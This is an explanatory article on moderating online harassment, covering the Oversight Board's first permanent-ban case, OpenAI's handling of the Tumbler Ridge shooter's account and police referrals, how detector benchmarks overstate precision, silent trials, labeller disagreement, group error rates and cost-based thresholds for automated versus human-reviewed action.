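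In a statement to the Board, the journalist alleged that the man had a history of violence, had stalked her offline and had harassed her from several accounts. She said that his posts set off a barrage of threats from his followers on several platforms. She also reported severe emotional effects and security measures that restricted her work and private life. The Board had no statement from the man, but it found that what she submitted supported the credibility of the threats.

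Meta had already restricted this account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, so it had plenty of warning. But each restriction only stopped the user from broadcasting live, and he could still make threats in ordinary posts. Meta had also promptly removed two of the five posts that the Board examined, one that used an anti-gay slur against politicians and one that showed a couple who appeared to be having oral sex on public transport. The three about the journalist stayed up until she used her contacts at the company. A recall figure that counts every post equally would not show that the system caught the lesser violations and missed the two posts that might have got somebody killed.

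The ban only partly solved her problem. Meta disabled other accounts linked to the same man, including two that had also targeted her, but he kept posting on other companies' platforms, where his audience was much smaller.

The Board also cites a survey in which more than 40% of women journalists reported offline harm linked to attacks that began online, more than double the 20% found in 2020. The respondents judged that link themselves, and the figure doesn't show how many of the attacks a detector could have caught. But it suggests that missing a harasser can lead to far worse harm than the distress of reading a message.

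The Board argued that the delay was also unfair to the man. If Meta had reacted sooner, he might have had more chances to understand what he had done wrong and change. The Board was also concerned that, for the gravest violations, Meta has no penalty between the ordinary strike system and a permanent ban. It suggested long but temporary suspensions where there are mitigating circumstances.

Most of the more than 750 public comments on this case came from users who disputed their own bans or didn't understand them. The case and the comments suggest that Meta took too long to ban a dangerous man while banning many harmless people too quickly. A looser threshold for bans reduces misses but causes more wrong bans. A service can still make both errors at once if it judges posts without their context, and reviewers who spend their day on wrong flags have less time for real threats.

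### The Board's principles for banning accounts

This was the Board's first case about a permanent ban, and it treated the case as a pilot. It therefore made no formal recommendations to Meta and instead set out principles for the whole industry:

- Companies should publish clear rules that separate violations leading to gradual penalties from those that bring an immediate ban, and say how many strikes lead to each penalty. Meta's own pages disagree on this: one says that a 30-day restriction on posting can follow five strikes, and another says ten.
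- Companies should tell users which rule they broke, what the penalty is, how to appeal, and whether automation or a government request played a part. Banned users should still be able to read this information.
- Platforms should share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence, and give journalists and other high-risk targets a dedicated channel for reporting threats.
- Users should be able to explain in writing why a ban is wrong. An appeal shouldn't run the same automated process on the same inputs, and people should review borderline cases, above all when a single violation leads to a ban.
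- Companies should publish how many accounts they disable and under which rules, how many of those bans followed a request from a government, and how many of the accounts they referred to the police.

The principles on reasons and appeals would make wrong bans less harmful, and a dedicated channel for journalists would reduce dangerous misses. Sharing information between platforms is riskier. It would have helped against a man who used several platforms, but if one company wrongly labels someone a violent threat, that person could lose accounts everywhere at once. The Board partly anticipates this problem by asking companies to share good practice on telling credible threats from rhetorical ones.

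The list of figures to publish includes how many accounts a company disables, but not how many of those bans later prove wrong. Estimating expected harm requires both.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police. The company confirmed to BetaKit that it banned the account for using its models "in furtherance of violent activities" (*OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*).

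In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy describes how the company handled the account (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected it, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer the case to the police. They banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. The Logic, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the messages referred to gun violence and that employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police. After the killer's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, despite a system meant to catch banned users who return.

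The detector flagged the right person and the reviewers banned her, so the formula would not count her as a miss. A more sensitive detector would have made no difference to the first account. OpenAI failed later, when it decided not to call the police and when it didn't notice her second account. The case is therefore weak evidence for flagging more people, and stronger evidence that a ban may do little about a user who is dangerous offline.

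We don't know whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting. It is also hard for outsiders to say whether the reviewers made a bad decision or a defensible one that ended terribly. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Even with the full messages, a fair judge would still need to know how many other users had written similar things to ChatGPT and harmed nobody.

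The public response has treated the decision as a failure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* that in September the province sued OpenAI over the same failure.

OpenAI has also lowered its threshold for referring users to the police. O'Leary wrote that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company may call the police, and that it would have referred the banned account under the new criteria. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect, but OpenAI didn't answer. The minister then asked the company to review a year of flagged messages again under the new criteria, according to The Logic. That review could show how many more people OpenAI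 would have referred to the police under the lower threshold.

### What a lower bar for calling the police would do

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff read each flagged conversation in context and may ban the user. They pass a small share of cases on for deeper investigation, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company has not said how many led to arrests or charges, how many concerned harmless people, or how the total compares with earlier quarters.

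People who are about to commit a serious attack are so rare that even careful reviewers could mostly be referring innocent people, although two hundred referrals is a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 50 of them will attempt a serious attack in a given quarter. Under a high bar, the company refers 200 users, 30 of whom are dangerous, so precision is 15%. Under a lower bar, it refers 2,000 users, 40 of whom are dangerous, so precision is 2%. By lowering the bar, the company finds ten more dangerous people but sends the police to 1,790 more innocent ones, or 179 for each extra dangerous person. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much better or worse, but OpenAI hasn't published enough to rule them out.

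Whether 179 is too many depends on what the police do. If they make a careful visit each time, 179 awkward conversations seem justified by a good chance of preventing a murder. But a referral can lead to much more than a conversation.

In June 2026 police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo arrested a 36-year-old farmer after OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. Over almost two months he had told ChatGPT about wanting to kill people, and the police believed he planned to kill his eight-year-old son within days. They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose at his home, according to a BBC report in Ukrainian (InternetUA, *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина*, 2026). A police chief said that everything the platform had reported proved true. The farmer denies that he meant to hurt his son,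 and his lawyer says he was just talking nonsense to a chatbot. He spent 54 days in custody. When the BBC report appeared in September, prosecutors had not charged him, but he had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from the boy.

The arrest of a father who told ChatGPT he wanted to kill his son may have been a rescue, and such messages give the police a strong reason to act quickly. Nobody can yet say whether it was a true or false positive. The evidence is also incomplete, according to the lawyer, who told reporters that OpenAI had handed over the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, notes that experts question how far chats can serve as evidence and stress the need to examine whole conversations.

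If every wrong referral in the invented example led to 54 days in custody, innocent people would together spend about 26 years there for each extra dangerous person found. Most wrong referrals would surely end sooner. But OpenAI doesn't control what the police do with a name, and it refers people in countries whose police and courts differ widely. A lower threshold for referral might also discourage people with violent thoughts from talking about them, including people who would never act on them and might otherwise accept help.

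Canadian experts urged caution about new reporting rules for reasons of privacy, according to BetaKit, but the legal clinic CIPPIC argues that enforceable legal duties are necessary where OpenAI's actions fall short of its promises. CIPPIC has a point, because a company that sets its own threshold can change it without telling anybody. But a law that punished only failures to report would push companies to refer every doubtful case, since a wrong referral harms the user more than the company. A better law would also make companies track what happened to the people they referred and publish the results. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it hasn't said which figures the report will contain.

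## Measuring a detector before it is switched on

A designer choosing between a strict detector and a loose one needs to know how many harassers each would catch and how many innocent people each would flag. A detector's published score rarely shows either number, because it usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of examples that people have labelled, and benchmarks tend to contain far more abuse than real traffic does.

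### Why a benchmark score reveals little about precision

*External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) uses a test set built from the real workload of a system that screens content for risks. Of its 1,500 examples, 934 are risky, and the paper states that this mixture is not an estimate of natural traffic. Enriching a test set this way reduces the labeling needed, because at a base rate of 0.1%, somebody would have to label about 934,000 cases to find 934 abusive ones. But the first detector in the running example would have a precision of 99.4% on such a mixture, compared with 8.7% on the service.

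How a company picks its examples can greatly change the share that is abusive. Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022), in *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, audited a model that Twitter used to keep mildly abusive tweets out of recommendations. Twitter chose some of the model's training tweets because they had high scores or because users seemed likely to report them, and about 30% of these were abusive. In a random sample weighted by views, about 2% were.

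Some metrics also fail to reflect the base rate. ROC AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random abusive message a higher score than a random innocent one, so it stays the same however rare abuse is. Average precision does depend on the base rate. To calculate it, a tester goes down the list of messages from the highest score, notes the precision at each abusive message, and averages those values. A detector that scored messages at random would have an average precision about equal to the base rate. On a sample close to Twitter's real traffic, the audited model had a ROC AUC of 0.963, which looks nearly perfect, but its area under the precision-recall curve (essentially its average precision) was only 0.657.

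Language and topics also differ between a benchmark and a service. *Evaluation in Online Safety* (2024), a discussion paper from the British regulator Ofcom, compared two detectors on HateXplain, a set of labelled social media comments. A model trained on similar comments found most of the hate speech, while Perspective missed most of it. The first model benefited from that similarity, an advantage a detector loses when a new service adopts it. Ofcom concluded that researchers have to test a classifier on the language of the platform they are studying, which none of the papers it reviewed that used an off-the-shelf classifier had done.

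### The NaijaHate study

Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024), in *NAIJAHATE*, measured how far performance falls on ordinary traffic. They collected 2.2 billion tweets from 2.8 million users who gave a location in Nigeria, and drew two random samples of 100 million tweets, one for training detectors and one for testing them. They used four Nigerian labellers, from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani ethnic groups. Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, merely offensive or neutral. A tweet counted as hateful only if it attacked someone for a characteristic such as ethnicity, religion or gender.

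The team began with 1,607 tweets, chosen mostly with lists of slurs and of communities that are often attacked, because random tweets would have included almost no hate speech. They trained a model on these, labelled 100 more tweets from those it scored highly, added them to the training data and repeated the process 25 times. They then tested thirteen models trained on this data, and also tested GPT-3.5 and Perspective without modifying them.

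| Test set | Share hateful | Average precision of the 13 models (mean) | GPT-3.5 | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets held back from the training data | about 30% | 74% | not tested | not tested |
| Tweets that the models scored highly | 50% | 82% | 60% | 60% |
| 30,000 random tweets | 0.16% | 21% | 3% | 4% |

The best model reached only 34% on the random tweets, and no threshold gave it both precision and recall above 50%.

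The low base rate explains part of this fall, but the hate speech in the random sample was also more varied. Only about 7% of the hateful tweets in the first training sample contained none of the listed keywords, compared with 94% of those in the random sample. A detector that learned mainly from slurs would have little basis for recognizing such tweets.

A model trained on HateXplain, an American dataset, did even worse. Its average precision was 84% on HateXplain's own held-back comments and 0.6% on random Nigerian tweets. For example, it gave very high scores to an ordinary Hausa greeting because the phrase for "how are you" contains a word spelled like an antisemitic slur.

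The models ranked in roughly the same order on all three test sets, so a benchmark can help a designer decide which detectors to try, even though it can't predict their precision in use.

The team also calculated how much hate speech human reviewers would find if they read the highest-scoring tweets first. Reading the top 1%, or about 9,200 tweets a day, would catch 60% of it. Reading the top 10%, or about 92,000 a day, would catch only 76%. At a base rate of 0.16%, Nigerian Twitter had roughly 1,500 hateful tweets a day, so about one in ten of the first 9,200 would be hateful, compared with about one in 350 of the next 83,000. A small team of reviewers could manage the first 9,200, but reading the rest would take nine times as much work and find about a quarter as much hate speech.

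These figures are imprecise because the random sample contained only 49 hateful tweets. With so few, a measured recall of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

### Newer tests on ordinary tweets

NaijaHate dates from 2024 and GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but several of the same researchers have since run larger tests. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used 240,000 random tweets from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Average precision was 87% on short sentences written to test particular skills, 40% on academic datasets and 9% on the random tweets. The two language models tested, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, did worse than Perspective on the random tweets in every language and country, though the team had the resources to run only small versions of these two models.

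HateDay also suggests that more training data is not enough. Detectors did better where the groups attacked in academic datasets resembled the groups attacked on Twitter, but the number of labelled examples was not significantly related to performance. Attacks on people for their politics were common in the random tweets but rare in the datasets. This comparison covers only twelve languages and countries, so it is not conclusive.

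Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*, expanded the dataset to 540,000 tweets and tested GPT-5.1, a much more capable language model. Like the older classifiers, it reached high recall only with very low precision. On average, 38% of the tweets that the older classifiers scored in the top 0.5% were crude or insulting without attacking a protected group. Other false positives quoted hate speech to discuss it.

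The test may have somewhat understated how precise GPT-5.1 can be. The researchers showed it each tweet in isolation, and their prompt counted "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate speech. The human labellers followed Twitter's policy, which they applied to incitement and direct attacks. A model applying the broader definition would flag tweets that the labellers had correctly left alone. A better prompt, the surrounding conversation or one of the stronger models released since might raise precision. The result is still a good reason to test a language model on ordinary traffic before using it to suspend accounts.

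### Running the detector silently

A service can avoid most of these problems by testing the detector on its own users before letting it punish anybody:

1. Run the detector on live traffic for several weeks and record its scores and flags, but take no action on them.
2. Draw one random sample from the flagged accounts and another from the unflagged accounts.
3. Mix the samples together and ask people to label them without seeing the scores. Someone who knows that the machine flagged an account is more likely to find something wrong with it.
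4. Weight each label by the number of accounts it represents.
5. Compare the scores with the labels to check calibration.

The labellers should see the same earlier messages and context that a reviewer would have in a real case. They also need a way to report a credible threat immediately, since a silent trial shouldn't prevent the service from helping someone in danger. The results apply only to the traffic of those weeks, so the service has to keep checking the detector after launch.

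The separate samples are necessary because a single random sample would contain hardly any flagged accounts. Suppose the team in the running example tries a stricter detector, which flags 1,056 of the service's 1,000,000 accounts. The team labels some flagged accounts, some that scored just below the threshold, and some of the rest.

| Accounts | Number | Labelled | Accounts per label | Harassers found | Estimated harassers |
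|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,056 | 400 | 2.64 | 360 | 950 |
| Highest-scoring unflagged | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| All others | 978,944 | 2,000 | 489 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 3,400 labelled accounts, 362 are harassers, so the unweighted base rate would be almost 11%. Applying the weights gives an estimate of 990 harassers in a million accounts, or about 0.1%, and puts the detector's estimated recall at 950 ÷ 990, or 96%.

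Calibration has to use the weighted labels too. Scores calibrated on a benchmark will usually be far too high on live traffic. In a test set that is half abusive, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a case is abusive. If the base rate drops to 1 in 1,000 and nothing else changes, the odds drop to 4 to 999, a probability of 0.4%. The service can correct this by replacing each score with the measured share of cases at that score that were abusive. It can't do this with a model that answers only yes or no, as GPT-5.1 did in the 2026 test.

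### How many cases to label

Since 360 of the 400 sampled flags were correct, the estimated precision is 90%. The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 400) = 0.029

That is about 3 percentage points either way. Halving the margin would take four times as many labels.

Testing the false positive rate directly takes much more work. To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 innocent cases, a tester must run it on about 30,000 innocent cases without an error. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of no errors in 30,000 cases would be 0.9999 to the power of 30,000, or about 5%. By an approximation called the rule of three, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ n after n cases without an error. If there is one error, the tester needs about 47,000 cases. The cases should also come from different people, because 30,000 messages by 300 users mostly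 show how the detector treats those 300.

A silent trial can estimate the same rate with far fewer labels, because every false positive is among the flagged accounts. In the example, between 7% and 13% of the 1,056 flags are wrong, or about 74 to 137 people. The service has roughly 999,000 innocent users, so the false positive rate is between 1 in 13,500 and 1 in 7,300. The team needed only 400 labels for this estimate, although it first had to run the detector on a million accounts.

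Recall is the hardest rate to measure, because the missed harassers are scattered among almost a million unflagged accounts. If the team had found just one harasser among the last 2,000 accounts, that account would have represented 489 people, and estimated recall would have fallen from 96% to 64%. Even with none found, the rule of three allows for as many as 1,500 missed harassers in the group from which those accounts were sampled. A team could instead take the harassers confirmed through user reports and check how many the detector had also flagged. This takes much less work, but it measures recall only for the kinds of harassment that people report.

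### How Meta samples its removals

Meta also calculates its precision figures from labelled samples, which it draws from content it has already acted on. It publishes each result as a range with 95% confidence. Two people may label the same item, with a third deciding if they disagree.

Meta acknowledges that its labellers sometimes make mistakes, but says these typically don't affect the measurement. It says the figure covers most of its enforcement actions. It samples several languages and is confident that the result represents the world as a whole, but precision could still be poor in some languages even if the global average is sound. Meta draws these samples only from content it acted on, so they can't be used to estimate how much abuse it missed.

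The published range accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes in the labels. If true precision is 90% and labellers misjudge 5% of the abusive items and 5% of the harmless ones, measured precision will be about 86%, however many items they label. A second labeller corrects careless errors but helps less when both labellers misunderstand the same joke or dialect.

Labelling mistakes distort an estimate of recall even more, because harassers are so rare among unflagged accounts that a few wrong labels can outnumber the correct ones. Suppose the people who label the last 2,000 accounts in the example wrongly call 1% of them harassers. When the sample is scaled up, those 20 mistakes would count as almost 9,800 missed harassers, and a detector with excellent recall would appear to catch only 9%. Someone should therefore recheck every "abusive" label in the unflagged sample. Tonneau and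 colleagues did something similar in 2026, when the lead author reviewed each tweet that any labeller had marked as hateful.

### When labellers disagree

People often differ about what counts as abuse, so some disagreements aren't mistakes. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of research, gives the example of a comment that three labellers consider harmless and two consider hateful. A majority vote labels the comment harmless. A detector that agrees is scored as correct, even though two of the five labellers would say it was wrong.

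Researchers at Stanford University estimated how much this practice overstates detectors' performance, as Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021) explains. They looked at how consistently each labeller judged similar material, and filtered out slips and changes of mind to find each person's settled opinion. The usual method gave toxicity detectors a ROC AUC of 0.95, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. When the researchers accounted for people's real disagreements, the figure fell to at most 0.73.

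The article also cites a study of tweets containing words from a hate speech lexicon. Labellers called only 5% of these tweets hate speech by majority vote, and only 1.3% unanimously. A detector that flagged every tweet with a listed word would therefore have a precision of 5% by the majority standard and 1.3% by the unanimous one.

High overall agreement between labellers can mislead when abuse is rare. In HateDay, all three labellers agreed on 93% of tweets, but most tweets are obviously harmless. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, and is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the larger dataset of Tonneau and colleagues, kappa was 0.50 overall and only 0.36 for Spanish. Of 423 hateful tweets they examined, all three labellers had originally chosen "hateful" for only 103.

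Clearer questions and a second review can remove some of the disagreement. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, labellers gave identical answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and identified compatible answers, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and the labellers usually accepted the other person's reading as valid.

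Who does the labelling also matters. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites a study in which African American and LGBTQ labellers found comments more toxic than a control group did. Labellers who all have similar backgrounds may agree closely on labels that many of a service's users would reject.

A designer can deal with this by reporting precision under more than one standard. If a majority of labellers considers 360 of the 400 flagged accounts abusive, but the labellers are unanimous about only 280, precision is 90% by majority and 70% by unanimity. That gap is much larger than the 3-point margin of error. Suspending someone automatically is unwise when trained people who have read the whole case can't agree that the person did anything wrong.

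### Error rates for different groups

Detectors can also treat some groups of users much worse than others. Yee and colleagues cite an early study, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap and colleagues, 2019), among the research that found higher false positive rates for Black users and other marginalised groups and identified labellers' bias against African-American English as a likely cause. Later work found that profanity and word choice contributed more to the bias than the dialect's grammar did.

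Yee and colleagues looked for such patterns at Twitter without collecting anyone's race or sexuality. They trained a simple model to predict, from a tweet's words, whether the abuse detector had wrongly flagged it, and then examined the 350 words that best predicted a mistake. These included identity terms such as "gay", "muslim", "jewish" and "queer"; slurs reclaimed by the groups they once insulted; and words such as "racist" that people use when objecting to abuse. Swear words also caused false positives when they had a purely grammatical role, as in "I saw his ass at the store yesterday".

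The team tried to fix the problem by adding about 46,000 random tweets containing many of these words to the training data, so that the detector would see more harmless uses. This helped with some words but made the problem worse for others, and the researchers couldn't find out why. Among other things, they measured how reliably the detector scored harmless tweets with a given word below abusive tweets without it. The gap between the best and worst words on this measure shrank only from 0.317 to 0.264. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that more training data has removed a bias without measuring it again.

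Newer studies find large differences between languages. In the 2026 study by Tonneau and colleagues, the best classifier had an average precision of 31% for French, 11% for English and 2% for Turkish. Hate speech was almost as common in Turkish as in French and more than twice as common as in English, so a lower base rate can't explain the Turkish result. The best classifier in all three languages was Perspective, which doesn't officially support Turkish. These figures combine false positives with misses, so they don't show which kind of error affects Turkish speakers more.

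Language models need such checks too. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found that they had trouble with subtle hate speech and implicit racial and gender bias, and handled underrepresented categories poorly. These errors are mostly misses, which leave the affected groups less protected. The same group can also suffer false positives, if a detector flags its harmless slang while missing coded insults against it.

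A detector with a low overall false positive rate can still have a high rate for a small group. The stricter detector in the example wrongly flags about 106 of 999,000 innocent users. Suppose 20,000 of the service's users write in a dialect that the detector often misreads, and 20 of those 20,000 are harassers.

| | Innocent users | Wrong flags | False positive rate | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
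| Dialect speakers | 19,980 | 40 | 1 in 500 | 19 | 32% |
| Everyone else | 979,020 | 66 | 1 in 14,800 | 931 | 93% |
| All users | 999,000 | 106 | 1 in 9,400 | 950 | 90% |

An innocent dialect speaker is about 30 times as likely as anyone else to be wrongly flagged. Two-thirds of the flagged dialect speakers have done nothing wrong, even though the detector's overall precision is 90%. The random sample of 400 flags would probably include only about 22 dialect speakers, too few to measure the detector's precision for this group to within 19 points. Since the detector flagged only 59 dialect speakers, the team should label them all.

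## Setting thresholds and choosing what the machine may do alone

A service that knows how often its detector is right at each score still has to choose the scores at which it acts. That choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and on whether a person can check the doubtful cases.

### The threshold without a reviewer

Suppose a detector gives an account a calibrated score of p, so that p is the probability that the account belongs to a harasser. If the service suspends the account, it punishes an innocent user with probability 1 − p. If it does nothing, it misses a harasser with probability p. Suspension does less expected harm when:

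p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a wrong suspension

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > cost of a wrong suspension ÷ (cost of a wrong suspension + cost of a miss)

If a wrong suspension does 20 units of harm and a miss does 5, the service should suspend accounts that score above 20 ÷ (20 + 5), or 0.8. At exactly 0.8, suspending the account and leaving it alone both have an expected harm of 4 units.

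Those harm values might suit crude insults. For credible death threats, the harm of a miss might be set at 180, which would lower the threshold to 0.1. About nine in ten of the people suspended at scores just above that would be innocent. Few services could defend this, which is a strong argument for having a person review such cases before anyone is suspended.

### Adding a reviewer

Now suppose that a reviewer who always decides correctly can check an account at a cost of 1. The service has three options:

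- Leaving the account alone has an expected cost of 5p.
- Reviewing it costs 1, whatever the score.
- Suspending it automatically has an expected cost of 20 × (1 − p).

Leaving the account alone is cheapest while 5p is below 1, which means at scores below 0.2. Automatic suspension is cheapest once 20 × (1 − p) is below 1, which means above 0.95. Everything from 0.2 to 0.95 belongs in the review band. In general:

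lower threshold = cost of a review ÷ cost of a miss

upper threshold = 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of a wrong suspension)

If a review cost 4 or more, it would never be worthwhile, because no account has an expected cost above 4 without one.

Researchers call this a reject option, and *Answer or Abstain* (2026) traces it to C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) presents Chow's rule with a penalty of 1 for either kind of error and c for a rejection. The machine decides alone only if p is below c or above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, it hands over every case with p between 0.2 and 0.8. The thresholds above extend the same reasoning to errors with unequal penalties.

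The harm of a miss affects only the lower threshold. If it rose from 5 to 500, the service should review accounts scoring 0.002 or higher, but the threshold for automatic suspension would stay at 0.95. More dangerous abuse therefore justifies more review but not more automatic suspensions, provided the reviewer decides quickly.

The stricter detector in the running example flagged 1,056 accounts, 950 of them correctly, and missed 50 harassers. Suppose 800 of the flagged accounts score above 0.95, and 10 of those belong to innocent users. Another 100 score between 0.8 and 0.95, with 10 innocent users, and the remaining 156 score between 0.2 and 0.8, with 86 innocent users.

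| Policy | Wrong suspensions | Misses | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend every flagged account | 106 | 50 | 0 | 2,370 |
| Suspend above 0.8, ignore the rest | 20 | 120 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Review every flagged account | 0 | 50 | 1,056 | 1,306 |
| Review from 0.2 to 0.95, suspend above | 10 | 50 | 256 | 706 |

Reviewing the 800 highest-scoring accounts as well would prevent the last ten wrong suspensions, at 80 reviews each. A designer who thinks preventing a wrong suspension is worth at least 80 reviews, rather than 20, should move the upper threshold to about 0.99.

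In TSPA's teaching example, human reviewers check content that scores between 0.8 and 0.99. If the scores were calibrated and the reviewers always right, those thresholds would imply that it is worth doing 100 reviews to prevent one wrong removal, but only 1.25 to prevent one miss. A wrong removal would then be 80 times as bad as a miss, which is hard to justify for harassment. But the numbers are only an illustration, and TSPA notes that a service may also set thresholds to limit false positives or to match what its reviewers can handle.

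When reviewers can't read every case in the band, they should take the ones where a review saves the most, as Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*. In the example, a review saves 3 at a score of 0.8, because the account has an expected cost of 4 without one, but only 0.5 at a score of 0.3. If the team has time only for reviews that save at least 1, the band shrinks to scores between 0.4 and 0.9. The service would then automatically suspend accounts scoring between 0.9 and 0.95 and ignore those between 0.2 and 0.4, so a shortage of reviewers increases both kinds of mistake. Meta ranks the cases in its own queues by predicted views, predicted severity and review time, according to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024).

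Leaving low-scoring cases alone is also an automatic decision. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) proposes using a language model to discard harmless cases before human review in queues that contain little real abuse. Meta said in 2025 that it was using language models to remove content from review queues when the models were highly confident that it broke no rule. This gives reviewers more time for cases that are more likely to be violations, but if a model wrongly discards a violation from the queue, no reviewer sees it.

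### When the scores or the reviewers are wrong

The thresholds work only if the scores are calibrated. If only 80% of the accounts that score 0.96 belong to harassers, automatically suspending one has an expected loss of 4, four times that of a review. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier findings that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are badly wrong.

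Language models tend to be overconfident. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six freely downloadable general-purpose models on about 1,400 examples from seven safety benchmarks, and all six were more confident than their accuracy justified. Temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of each score's odds by a single number fitted on labelled cases, reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Dividing by 2, for instance, lowers a score of 0.99 to about 0.91, which would move an account in the example from automatic suspension to review.

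Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so the model gets no better at distinguishing abuse from harmless messages. About half of Hu's examples were harmful, so a service would have to fit the correction again on its own traffic. Thresholds don't carry over between models either. On the same examples, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Both models are small and far from the best now available, but a designer who replaces any model should expect to set the thresholds again.

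A model that is better at detecting errors can still lead to worse decisions if it gets the small probabilities wrong. Yu and colleagues tested review rules on an unrelated problem, predicting the days when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. They set a penalty of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. They built a model that combined six kinds of evidence about whether a prediction was wrong. It ranked the errors slightly better than the predictor's own confidence did, with a ROC AUC of 0.889 against 0.869. Yet the total penalty was higher with the new model, at 0.567 a day against 0.416 with Chow's rule.

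A miss is weighted so heavily that a day predicted to be safe needs review once the risk of error passes 1%, and the new model had only 1,195 examples from which to learn such small risks. It sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% under Chow's rule. The problem is harder for a service that wants to review possible death threats with scores of 0.002 or higher, because it would need thousands of labelled cases to tell a risk of 0.2% from one of 0.1%.

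Reviewers also make mistakes, which makes each review less useful. If they were right 90% of the time, the band in the example would narrow to between 0.46 and 0.92.

### A threshold for each action

A service can also take much milder action than suspending someone. The threshold formula works for any action if we replace the cost of a miss with the harm that the action would prevent. This table keeps the earlier costs for suspension and uses invented costs for the other actions.

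| Action | Harm to an innocent user | Harm prevented if the user is abusive | Better than nothing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Showing the message to fewer people | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Hiding the message | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Delaying the user's posts until someone checks them | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Restricting the account for a week | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Permanent suspension | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |

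An action can be better than doing nothing and still be worse than a milder action. Permanent suspension prevents 1 unit more harm than a week's restriction when the user is abusive, but it does 14 units more harm to an innocent user. Suspension is therefore better than restriction only when the probability that the user is abusive is above 14 ÷ 15, or about 0.93. A designer who compares suspension only with doing nothing will set the threshold too low.

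A high score also doesn't mean the abuse is severe. A message may have a 99% chance of being a mild insult, but banning its author for life would still be absurd. The service should separately judge how bad the suspected abuse is, and use that judgment to set the harshest penalty it would consider.

A warning may be enough for people who broke a rule by accident. Meta lets users remove their first strike for a less serious violation by completing a short course on the rules. Users removed more than two million strikes this way in three months, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Nearly half of the people who answered a question about their violation said they hadn't known the rule. Some were surely making excuses, but a ban would be a poor way to teach the others. Discord's senior director of policy, Savannah Badalich, described a similar new warning system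 in Platformer's *Inside Discord's reform movement for banned users* as a way to give "people who have had a bad day the chance to change".

Milder actions are especially useful while a case waits for review. The three-zone calculation assumed an immediate decision, but a harasser can do a lot of damage in the hours before a reviewer reads the case. Hiding the message in the meantime protects the target and does little harm to an innocent author. The service can therefore hide the message automatically at a score of 0.4 and leave the suspension to a person.

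### What hiding and deleting comments did on Facebook

The harm that an action prevents depends partly on what the user does next. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) measured this in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, using 412 million public comments that 1.3 million American adults posted on Facebook between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who hadn't chosen to see all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment, warned the commenter and, if they had a recent violation, suspended them for a day.

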